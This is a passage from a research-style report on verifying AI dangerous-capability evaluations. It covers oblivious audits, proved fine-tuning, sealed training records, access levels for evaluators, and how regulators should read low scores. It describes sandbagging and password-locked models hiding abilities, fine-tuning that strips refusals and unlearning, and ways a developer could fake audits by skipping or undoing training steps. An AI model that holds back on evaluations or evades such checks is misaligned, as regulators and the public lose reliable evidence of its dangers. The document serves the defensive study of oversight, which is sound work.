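Even with the commitment, the model's answers to some inputs can reveal very little about its answers to others. Random sampling solves this for someone estimating an average, but it remains a serious problem for someone looking for the one prompt that brings out a dangerous ability. The 128-bit lock is the extreme case.

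### Hiding the auditor's queries

An auditor may have good reasons to keep its prompts from the developer. The prompts may contain secret information about weapons, or attack methods that would be dangerous to share. A developer that saw the prompts could also train its next model to fail on them without removing the underlying ability.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a related case from a 2025 Reuters report. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for fraudulent advertisements. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which gave the regulators a misleading picture of how well it was dealing with fraud.

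In an oblivious audit, the provider doesn't know which of its answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the provider runs its model on all of them. The auditor then retrieves the answers it wants through private information retrieval. For each one, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 for that answer and a 0 for every other answer. Without decrypting the list, the provider combines it with the whole table of answers and returns a result that only the auditor can read.

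A provider has a harder time faking a good result if it doesn't know which questions count. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, it could hide a difference of one percentage point between the groups by changing two answers. If the questions that count are hidden in a larger set, it has to change answers throughout that set.

Godinot and colleagues simulated a provider that wanted to hide half the difference between racial groups in a dataset on reoffending. It had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. They also assumed the auditor knew the model's true answers to 50 of the questions. With these as a check, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68% to 90%. On a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, so the method isn't always enough. The retrieval takes only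 about a tenth of a second for a one-gibibyte table.

Proved query access does not need this protection against false answers, because a proof exposes even one changed answer. Private retrieval could still hide which questions interest the auditor, but the developer would know all the candidate questions and have to answer every one, including the decoys.

The larger problem is that the two sides have to agree on the questions beforehand. An agent's second input depends on the result of its first command, so nobody can list all the inputs in advance. A network-attack test therefore can't work this way, except perhaps for its opening prompts.

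Fully private inference would let the developer run the model on encrypted prompts, without a list of candidates. Godinot and colleagues consider this too restrictive in practice for now. It adds a lot of computation and communication, often requires changes to the model, and needs further work to prove that the answers are right. Secure hardware could hide the prompts with less overhead if both sides trusted it.

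### Delays, query limits and leaks

Adaptive audits can be slow because each input depends on the previous answer. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a 512-token sequence takes 131 seconds, counting only the operations their prototype covers. If the auditor waited that long in each of 1,000 rounds, a single attempt would take about 36 hours. For a model with only 124 million weights, Wang projects about 14 minutes per proof if one machine proves the layers one after another. Wang also rules out real-time conversation.

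The auditor doesn't have to wait for the proof, however. The developer can return a signed answer immediately, commit to the intermediate values and prove the answer later. The auditor continues, assuming the answer is genuine. If the proof fails, the auditor has wasted some time but has caught the developer cheating.

The developer also doesn't have to prove every answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the answers that a language-model service gives. Suppose the service cheats on a fraction α of requests, and a check exposes a false answer with probability d. The number of checks needed to keep its chance of escaping down to η is:

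N = log η / log(1 − αd)

If the service gives false answers to 10% of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of exposing a false answer, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. A full proof exposes every false answer it covers, so 29 proofs would give the same chance.

A developer trying to hide an ability might need to falsify only a few answers, though. If it falsified one answer in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 full proofs for the same 95% chance of catching one. A single faked failure early in the audit could persuade the auditor to abandon a promising scaffold. The auditor should therefore also ask for proofs of the answers that led it to change its approach.

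Developers will usually also want to limit the number of queries. Godinot and colleagues note that auditors have limited query budgets, which they would agree on with the platform beforehand. Even a budget of 10,000 queries would allow only ten attempts of 1,000 rounds each, far too few to compare several scaffolds on 100 exercises. The auditor and developer would do better to agree on a number of full attempts and a token budget for each.

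Both sides also need a reliable record of how many queries the auditor has used. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for private audits on secure hardware, has the parties sign each question along with a running count. It links the questions and answers in a chain of hashes, so altering an earlier entry would change all the later hashes. Proved query access could use the same kind of record to show that the auditor stayed within the query limit and that neither side deleted an answer.

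Query access lets the auditor see every answer, which brings back the risk of copycat models, and proved token probabilities would make copying easier. Limits on queries therefore also protect the developer's secrets. The auditor needs its own secure computers in case the answers include working attack code.

Proofs that leak a little about the weights are especially dangerous with query access, because an auditor collects so many of them. Sable, whose proofs leak this way, would cut the proving time for an attempt of 1,000 rounds of 512 tokens to about two or three hours. But at one proof per round, 20 attempts would give the auditor the roughly 20,000 proofs needed to recover a confidential model's weights.

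## Fine-tuning, which queries cannot reach

Every answer an auditor receives comes from the same committed weights W, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. An attacker who can train the model further can turn W into new weights W′ with a different hash, so a proof about W establishes nothing about the score of W′.

Knowing every answer a model would give is not enough to determine how it would respond to training. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x for an input x. In one copy both weights are 0, and in another a is 0 and b is 5. Both copies output 0 for every input, so no query can distinguish them, and a developer could honestly prove each of those outputs.

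We now train each copy on a single example, where the right output for x = 1 is 1. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the squared error. In the first copy, a small change to either weight alone doesn't affect the error, so training never changes the weights. In the second, raising a reduces the error, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves a to 0.1 and the output to 0.5, halfway to the right answer.

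Real language models are far more complicated. Their answers give some indication of how well they would train, but there is no rule for inferring one from the other. An attacker who can train the model can attain at least as high a score as one who can only query it, because they can always choose not to train. A proved score for W is therefore a valid lower bound for both attackers, but it may be much weaker for the one who can train.

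### Who can train the model

Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain them, given enough hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge such a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by the version they release. Most users lack the skill to do this, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to run.

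Tse and colleagues also describe research on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer could apply one of these methods, honestly prove a very low score and release the weights, and someone might restore the ability by fine-tuning the model the same day. The protection seems to last much longer when developers filter dangerous material out of the original training data, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

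Someone who steals confidential weights can do everything that a user of released weights can. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom. They upload training examples, and the developer trains the model, keeps the result on its own servers, and can inspect the examples and monitor use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers nonetheless used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open-weight Llama 2.

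The developer's own updates raise the same issue. A proof from March still holds for the March weights, but it doesn't cover a retrained model that the developer sells in June. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture or tools.

An attacker cannot reach W′ if the weights are secure, the developer offers no fine-tuning, and the model never changes. Even then, fine-tuning is useful to the auditor because it can reveal abilities that a clever prompt might also bring out.

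### What fine-tuning has added in experiments

The clearest results come from models whose abilities researchers had hidden, because the researchers already knew what full performance looked like. In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that one good demonstration could often recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, prompting was unreliable, while training on a single correct demonstration recovered full performance.

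These experiments show that training can recover an ability the model already has. An attacker may also want to extend what the model can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models. They played the part of an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

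The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. A first round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero with little effect on general ability. Further rounds targeted biology and network attacks separately.

For network attacks, the model trained on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, with a command line and a web browser. Wallace and colleagues kept professional-level exercises for the final test. The model's score on these rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of OpenAI's o3, the company's strongest comparison model. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Other methods, such as training on successful attempts by a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

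Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused these exercises, so removing refusals couldn't help. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon. The model had also already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

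In biology, fine-tuning made a bigger difference. The released model scored about zero on one set of long-answer questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by one point.

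OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain using only eight hours on one high-end GPU. They started with an open-weight coding model of 32 billion weights and a standard scaffold. Its success rate on a test set of 36 hacking exercises for high-school students rose by more than 40% in relative terms (a 40% rise would take a rate of 50% to 70%). This figure does not measure the effect of training alone, because they studied five ways of improving the agent: repeated attempts, more turns, rewritten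 prompts, a redesigned workflow and self-training.

Self-training works without outside examples. The model attempts a set of practice exercises, a program keeps the attempts that succeeded, and the model trains on those. Network attacks suit this method because success is easy to check.

The results from OpenAI and from Wei and colleagues resemble those for scaffolds, where a strong starting point leaves less to gain. Both come from models that are now well behind the best. Every model in OpenAI's study failed on simulated networks that were simpler than real company networks, and newer models have since completed longer simulated attacks. The small gain for gpt-oss in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how much fine-tuning would add to a current model.

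### Why fine-tuning gives no ceiling

Wallace and colleagues wanted to understand the "ceiling" for misuse, but they acknowledge that they may not have reached the highest possible score. They used basic scaffolds and a small set of training exercises that left out many skills, including exploiting real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although a comparison with a model that had seen about twice as much biology suggested that this would not bring a quick gain.

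For some abilities, nobody has good examples to train on. In the 2024 study of hidden abilities, the researchers also trained models on demonstrations from a weaker model. The trained models performed better than the weaker model but below their own full ability, and more of the same demonstrations didn't close the gap. An evaluator who wants to test for skills beyond those of any available human expert could face the same problem.

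Reinforcement learning and self-training don't need demonstrations, but they need some successes to learn from. If a model succeeds at an exercise once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. An evaluator who stops at 100 will probably conclude that there are no successes to train on. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will probably find one, train on it and make the next one more likely. Partial credit for completing early steps of an attack can also give the model something to learn from, but then the outcome depends on how well the evaluator designed the rewards.

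Tse and colleagues write that tests involving fine-tuning provide tighter upper bounds than ordinary queries do. This is reasonable if "upper bound" means an estimate of what particular attackers could achieve. As with a strong red team, the estimate depends on the evaluator having better data, skill and computing than the attacker. OpenAI's study provides some support for that premise when the attacker is a novice, because assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The support is weaker when the attacker is a state with its own private data. Strictly, any fine-tuned model's score is another lower bound, since a different dataset or method might have produced a higher one.

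Extensive fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell where the ability came from, because training with enough good data could teach the skill to almost any large model. Evaluators can address this by giving an existing public model the same training. If that model reaches a similar score, releasing the new weights would add little to what attackers can already do. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with other open-weight models but did not fine-tune them, so it probably underestimated how capable those models could become.

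### Proving that the training took place

An auditor can fine-tune public weights without anyone's help. For confidential weights, the developer has to do the training, and a developer that wants a low score could skip most of the training steps, or use a learning rate so small that nothing changes, and then report that fine-tuning made no difference.

In proved fine-tuning, the auditor chooses the training data D, the settings c, such as the learning rate and number of steps, and the random numbers ρ. The developer has already committed to W, with hash h. It carries out the training, commits to the result with a new hash h′, and proves that:

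There are weights W and W′ such that H(W) = h, H(W′) = h′, W′ = Train(W, D, c, ρ) and Score(W′, e, r) = s′.

The last part is an ordinary proved score for W′. Together, the parts show that someone with training access to W can reach s′ with this data and these settings. The auditor could also query W′ and then try another training recipe.

A direct way to prove the training is to prove every step. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, was the first system to do this for fine-tuning large language models. It uses LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a correction of rank 8 needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

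Each training step runs the model on an example and computes its error, works backwards to find how each trainable number affected that error, and then updates those numbers. VeriLoRA proves all three parts while hiding the weights and the training data. For proved fine-tuning, the circuit would also have to check that the examples came from the auditor's dataset and that each step started where the last one ended.

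On one A100 GPU, proving a step took 121.93 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249.38 seconds for one with 13 billion. At those rates, 1,000 steps would take about 34 to 69 hours. But these times exclude the commitments to intermediate values, which Liao and colleagues report separately as taking 156 to 554 seconds. Most of those values change at every step. If the developer had to redo all the commitments each time, 1,000 steps would take about 77 to 223 hours in total.

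The measurements also cover only steps with a single training example. Fine-tuning often uses a batch of examples per step, and with a batch of 32 the total could reach roughly 100 to 300 days of GPU time if the work grows in proportion to batch size. The developer can save the intermediate states during training and prove different steps in parallel, so a dozen GPUs could finish within four weeks. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each recipe would cost about $6,000 to $18,000. A large developer could afford that, but an auditor would want to try many recipes, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights.

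VeriLoRA also covers only a narrow kind of training. Its corrections apply to one type of matrix in each layer, and the model learns from fixed text. To prove the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used, a developer would also have to prove the model's own attempts, the responses from its tools and the rewards.

### Checking the finished weights

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves only the finished model's loss on the auditor's text, not the training itself, so proving time does not depend on how many steps the developer trained for. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate 131 seconds per sequence, about half the time VeriLoRA needs to prove a single training step.

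Their system can also compare two committed models and prove that one has a lower loss than the other. After fine-tuning, the auditor could supply new solved exercises and ask for proof that W′ predicts the solutions better than W does. The auditor could decide how much improvement to demand by first training a public model of similar size on the same data.

This check would catch a developer that did no training. It would not show that W′ came from W, or that the developer followed the auditor's recipe. A developer could train until W′ just met the required loss and then stop, so passing the check doesn't show that the training was thorough. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee more successful attacks, because a model may learn to predict the wording of a solution without learning to recover from its own mistakes.

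### Sealed records and selective replay

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) checks part of the training instead of proving all of it. The developer commits to a record of every step, saves the complete training state at regular intervals and seals the whole history. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the history is sealed. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results. In tests on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals exactly, although this required matching hardware and software.

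Repeating a training step for a 7-billion-weight model took about 3.6 seconds. The developer had to use settings that make training exactly repeatable. Together with record-keeping, these settings slowed training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text.

The number of checks needed depends on how many steps the developer falsified. If one of 200 steps is false, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of selecting it. With five false steps, the chance of selecting at least one rises to 23%. A developer that wants fine-tuning to fail would usually have to spoil much more of the training. If it skipped half of 1,000 updates, ten random checks would miss every skipped one only about one time in 1,000.

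Xia and colleagues also tried directing the checks towards suspicious steps, using the reported changes in loss and the size of each update. For steps with a learning rate four times too high, this required fewer checks for the same chance of selecting a false step, and cut auditing time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. But it did poorly on skipped updates, which are the more natural trick for a developer that wants a low score. In 200-step runs, only 1 of 15 skipped updates ranked among the most suspicious 15% of steps. When none did, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks.

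A developer could also train properly and then undo everything in one large final update. Random checks would probably miss that step, so the auditor should always check the last few steps and any unusually large update.

ReplayAudit's main drawback for confidential models is that the auditor sees the weights and the training data. Xia and colleagues designed it for a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model. An auditor with that much access could do the fine-tuning itself. It would be more useful here if the developer sealed the record of every step and then gave zero-knowledge proofs of the steps the auditor selects. VeriML, an earlier system that Xia and colleagues cite, already proves randomly selected training steps. Proving ten steps would take about 1% as much work as proving 1,000, and would almost certainly catch a developer that had skipped half of the steps.

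### Secure hardware

The whole procedure could take less computation if secure hardware ran the training as well as the test. The hardware would then sign a statement linking the hashes of W, W′ and the data to the score. The auditor would load its training data in encrypted form so that the developer never sees it, which matters if the examples include dangerous attack methods.

Schnabl and colleagues built the testing part of this. In their design, the hardware attests during a preparation step that a quantized model came from a particular original, and they suggest that the same step could include fine-tuning. Their prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the secure compartment and $0.12 on a GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU therefore multiplied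 the cost by about 22, and the secure compartment roughly doubled it again. They expect a version on secure GPUs to have an overhead as small as five times, far below that of VeriLoRA's proofs.

A signed statement from secure hardware, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks, including side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The risk is greater when the developer being audited owns the machine and can tamper with it in private.

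Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a result harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break every manufacturer's hardware. But it would also make the weights easier to steal, because one broken chip could leak them. Model size is also a constraint. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, secure computing did not extend across several GPUs, so a leading model would have been too large to audit this way.

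### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access that outside evaluators might receive into three levels. Each includes everything in the level below, so for the same cost limit K, the attainable scores satisfy:

S₁(K) ≤ S₂(K) ≤ S₃(K)

At the first level, AL1, evaluators can query the model and read its reasoning. They can also switch off the filters and test versions without refusal training. Their best score is a lower bound on what an attacker could get through queries. Proved query access would make evaluators more confident that the answers came from the committed model, but it wouldn't let them try anything new.

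AL2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to tokens. They can then obtain a lower bound on the capability available to customers of a fine-tuning service, and a better one for people who download or steal the weights. Proved fine-tuning would be useful at this level. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 today, and note that some have already offered parts of it.

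AL3 adds the model's internal activations and its gradients, which show how each weight affects the error. Evaluators can also write their own loss function, the formula that training minimises, so they could reward successful attempts, as OpenAI did, even if the developer's usual service only trains a model to imitate examples. Gradients make it easier to search for effective inputs, and activations may show signs of an ability that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Such signs justify more testing, but only a higher score raises the lower bound.

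A thief with the weights has all the technical access in AL3. An evaluator limited to AL2 has fewer options, so a failed attempt at AL2 is weak evidence that a thief would fail too. Time also matters, because an evaluator with full access and five days may do worse than one with less access and a month to build good training data. Charnock and colleagues give at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

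AL3 is also the hardest level to combine with secrecy. Gradients and activations can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. A zero-knowledge proof that the gradients are correct doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator still receives the gradients. Charnock and colleagues suggest running evaluations on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They report that no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 access on a closed model.

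## What regulators and outside researchers can infer

Most people who read a proved score have no access to the model, so what they can infer depends on how much the developer discloses about the test. The regulator in the earlier example, with a 20% danger threshold on network-attack exercises, wants to know whether the attainable score, S*(K), reaches that threshold for the attackers it is worried about.

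### A score and a proof

If the developer publishes the score, the proof and a set of hashes but keeps the prompts, scaffold and token budget private, a regulator can conclude almost nothing from a low score. Every model scores 5% or less under some procedure, and a developer that allowed only 100 tokens per attempt could probably prove a score of zero for the most capable model in the world. The regulator may still believe that the developer made an honest effort, but it needs reasons other than the proof.

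A proved score of 31% is more informative, because a developer that faces restrictions above 20% has no reason to inflate its score. The regulator still can't check that the procedure was within an attacker's means. The prompt might have contained a complete attack, or the grader might have accepted failed attempts. But the regulator can sensibly treat the model as over the threshold unless the developer shows what went wrong with the test.

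### The elicitation as well

If the developer also publishes its prompts, scaffold, tools, token budget and grading rule, readers can check whether a high score came from a procedure an ordinary attacker could afford and whether the prompts gave away the answers. If the procedure passes both checks, a score of 31% is good evidence that the model is over the threshold.

When a score is low, readers can look for what the developer left out. They might notice that the token budget was a small fraction of what other testers use, or that the scaffold gave the model no way to recover from an error.

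Regulators and outside researchers can also try the published procedure on a model whose weights are public. Suppose other teams have got that model to solve 30% of similar exercises. If the developer's procedure gets only 6% from it, the procedure is weak, and a low score on the confidential model means little. If it gets 29%, the low score deserves more weight, though a newer model may respond best to different methods.

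### Scores over a range of budgets

A developer can also publish proved scores at several token budgets. This needn't take much more computation than a single score. If nothing in the run depends on the budget, one long attempt at each exercise is enough, and readers can count how many exercises the model had solved by each budget. The developer should commit to the largest budget beforehand, because otherwise it could end the curve just before a steep rise.

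If the curve crosses 20%, the crossing point shows roughly how much an attacker would have to spend. Far more people could afford to misuse a model that crosses at $5 per attempt than one that crosses at $5,000.

Published scores that all stay below a 20% threshold can still be a warning. Suppose a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens, 9% with 10 million and 13% with 50 million. Each fivefold increase in tokens adds four percentage points, so if the trend continues, the model will reach 20% at about 840 million tokens. UK AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so if costs rose in proportion, each attempt would cost roughly $170. A regulator worried about organised criminals should therefore treat this model as likely to cross the threshold.

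Scores of 12%, 13% and 13% would be more reassuring, but only about attackers who run the same agent for longer.

### Independent elicitation

The most useful disclosure is the result of a test by people who were trying to get a high score. If an outside team gets 31% from a model for which the developer proved 12%, then 31% becomes the new lower bound on the attainable score. The commitment shows that both teams tested the same weights. Without it, the developer could blame the difference on a change of model.

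If the developer's network-attack score was 19 points too low, the regulator also has reason to doubt the developer's methods, and therefore its low scores on other tests, such as biology.

If the outside team gets only 14%, the regulator has better evidence that the model is below the threshold than the developer could provide alone. How much better depends on the team's time, skill and access. It also depends on whether the team tried anything new, because two teams that use the same published scaffold are likely to fail for the same reason.

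### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a low score should change a regulator's mind. In this invented example, a model is "capable" if its attainable score is at least 20%, and the regulator starts with a 30% probability that the model being tested is capable. An incapable model scores below 20% in 98% of tests. In the other 2%, leaked tasks or bad grading raise its score to 20% or more.

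Under weak elicitation, a capable model scores low 60% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model is capable is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 21%

Under strong elicitation, a capable model scores low only 10% of the time, and the result is:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 4%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable. Both tests give low scores to 686 of the 700 incapable models. The weak test also gives low scores to 180 of the capable models, and the strong test to only 30.

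Interpreting a high score depends much less on the strength of the elicitation than interpreting a low one does. After a high score, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability rises to 90% if the elicitation was weak and 95% if it was strong. Weak elicitation makes high scores rarer but only slightly less credible.

Now suppose the developer offers no proof. If its model scores high, there is some chance that the developer lies and reports a low score. The table gives the probability that the model is capable, given that the developer reported a low score.

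| Chance that the developer hides a high score | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (proved score) | 21% | 4% |
| 20% | 23% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

A proof moves the regulator to the top row, however honest it thought the developer was. A capable model still scores low 60% of the time under weak elicitation and 10% under strong elicitation. If the developer had a 20% chance of lying, the proof lowers the probability that a low-scoring model is capable from 23% to 21% under weak elicitation, and from 11% to 4% under strong elicitation. Proofs are therefore most useful to a regulator that has already made sure elicitation is strong.

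A regulator could use the same calculation to set a standard. Suppose it will waive extra safeguards only if the probability that the model is capable is below 5%. With a starting probability of 30%, it needs a test that misses no more than about 12% of capable models. If the model's predecessor came close to the threshold and the starting probability is 60%, even the strong test leaves a 13% probability that the model is capable, which is above the 5% limit.

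The miss rate is hard to know in practice. A regulator could estimate it by taking earlier models that turned out to be capable and counting how many the developer's methods had missed. If the methods missed 2 of 20, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. At a miss rate of 32%, a model with a low score would still have a 12% probability of being capable. These records also omit capable models that nobody has yet recognised as such, so the true miss rate is probably higher than an estimate based on them.

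### When the prompts stay secret

A developer may commit to its prompts without publishing them, because they would be useful to attackers or contain commercial secrets.

Outsiders then can't judge how strong the elicitation was, so they can agree on every published fact and still disagree about how likely the model is to be capable. In the example, someone who thought weak and strong elicitation equally likely would use the average miss rate of 35% and, after a low score, would put the probability that the model is capable at 13%. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance of weak elicitation would put it at 18%.

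The developer could narrow the disagreement without revealing the prompts. It could prove that the hidden procedure allows at least 50 million tokens per attempt. It could also run the same procedure on a public model and prove the resulting score. If outsiders know good elicitation gets about 30% from the public model, a proved 29% would show that the hidden procedure works on at least one model. The developer might still have written a scaffold that works well with the public model and badly with its own, so somebody has to read the code.

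A regulator with confidential access could hash the files it receives and compare the results with the published commitments, to confirm that the files are the prompts and scaffold that produced the proved score. It could then read the failed attempts and might find, for example, that a third of the attempts ended when a tool crashed. It could fix obvious problems like this and rerun the test.

The regulator needn't publish any of this material. A short statement that the elicitation was strong, with an estimate of how often it misses capable models, would let an outsider who trusts the regulator lower their figure from 13% to 4%. A statement that the elicitation was weak would raise it to 21%.

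### From a low score to "unable"

Developers sometimes want to claim that a model is unable to help with serious harm, not just that it scored low. Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how dangerous particular models will be in a particular deployment. The tester chooses a measure of risk, builds tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, elicits the model's best performance on them and extrapolates to the real risk. Drawing on Redwood Research's analysis, the argument needs six premises:

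1. The committed weights obtained the reported score under the testers' best procedure.
2. The testers were at least as able as the attackers they stood in for.
3. The conditions in which people use the model stay as they were in the test.
4. Anyone who could cause the harm with this model could also get a high score on the test tasks with it.
5. The model did not hold back.
6. The score is below the threshold even after adding a margin for error.

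If all six premises hold, the expected attackers can't get a dangerous result from the model under those conditions. A proof establishes only the first. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 53% chance that all six were true, and proving the first would raise this to 59%. The model might still be safe if a premise failed, but regulators could no longer infer that from this argument.

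A red team doesn't automatically lose its advantage over lone terrorists when new techniques appear because, as Redwood Research notes, both can read the same published research. Lack of time may be a bigger problem. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers describes a typical outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. This description is meant for protecting model weights from theft, but it is also a reasonable guide to the people a red team might have to match. Ten people working for four months put in about 800 working days, so a red team with 20 business days would need about 40 people to match them.

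The third premise, that conditions stay fixed, fails if the developer connects the model to new tools or lets it run for longer, or if someone publishes a much better scaffold. The developer can forecast such changes or repeat the test as they happen.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) explains why the fourth premise, representative tasks, is demanding. Success on the test task must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous one. A low score on a test of finding new software flaws would not be reassuring if attackers could instead use the model to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords.

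The paper argues that evaluators might justify this premise for human misuse if they understand the possible attack routes as well as the attackers do. It is less clear how to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a route that no human would take. As an example of how differently models can work, Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

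The fifth premise, that the model does not hold back, rules out more than deliberate sandbagging. Redwood Research also mentions models that keep an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it, and models that imitate how a human would perform instead of performing as well as they can.

A score that fits the trend from earlier and smaller models is evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, and so is generally better performance on easy tasks than on hard ones. A model that underperformed on only a few tasks would risk standing out, while ordinary training would be more likely to remove a habit of underperforming on many, because developers work hard to improve their models. These constraints are weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict.

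Proved scores could help outsiders judge the trend across a series of models. If a developer commits to every model in the series and proves each one's score on the same test, it can't invent a smooth trend. But a proof that reveals only the total score hides which tasks the model failed, so outsiders can't look for odd patterns in the failures.

Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging, but its success depends on which tasks the developer trains on. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may never correct this behavior.

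**A safety margin.** The last premise has to allow for both sampling error and missed elicitation. Let U be the upper end of the confidence interval for the average score under the testers' procedure, m the extra points that attackers might gain, and t the threshold. The premise is:

U + m < t

In the earlier example, a model solved 12 of 100 exercises and the interval ran up to about 20%. A threshold of 20% therefore leaves no room for m, and even with perfect elicitation the result wouldn't be a convincing argument that the model lacks the capability. If the model had solved 5 of 100, the interval would run up to about 11%, leaving nine percentage points for m, less than half of what procedure B added.

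### Attackers who can only send queries

The inability argument is easiest to make when attackers can only send queries to a service that the developer runs. The red team then doesn't have to consider attackers who retrain the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters and, if a repeat test shows that the model has become dangerous, withdraw it. The developer loses these options after releasing the weights.

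The conclusion still holds only for a limited time. Suppose an attacker has a fixed amount of money, the price of tokens halves every year, and each doubling of the token budget adds three points. A nine-point margin would be gone in three years even if nobody invented anything. A better scaffold could eliminate it in a day. Attackers might also combine the model with others, for example by sending the requests it refuses to a public model that has no safeguards. If someone steals the weights, the red team's result no longer covers the relevant attackers.

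A regulator could therefore accept a claim of inability for a limited period, such as six months, and end that period early if conditions change. Commitments to the model's weights would make repeat tests more reliable. If the developer keeps the old weights, the regulator can ask it to run last year's model with this year's methods and prove that the weights have the same hash. The regulator could then directly measure how many points the original test had missed.

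### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's requirements, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

The Act itself is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first formal step came on 24 August, when the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to model developers, with additional questions for those whose models fall under the extra duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways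 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

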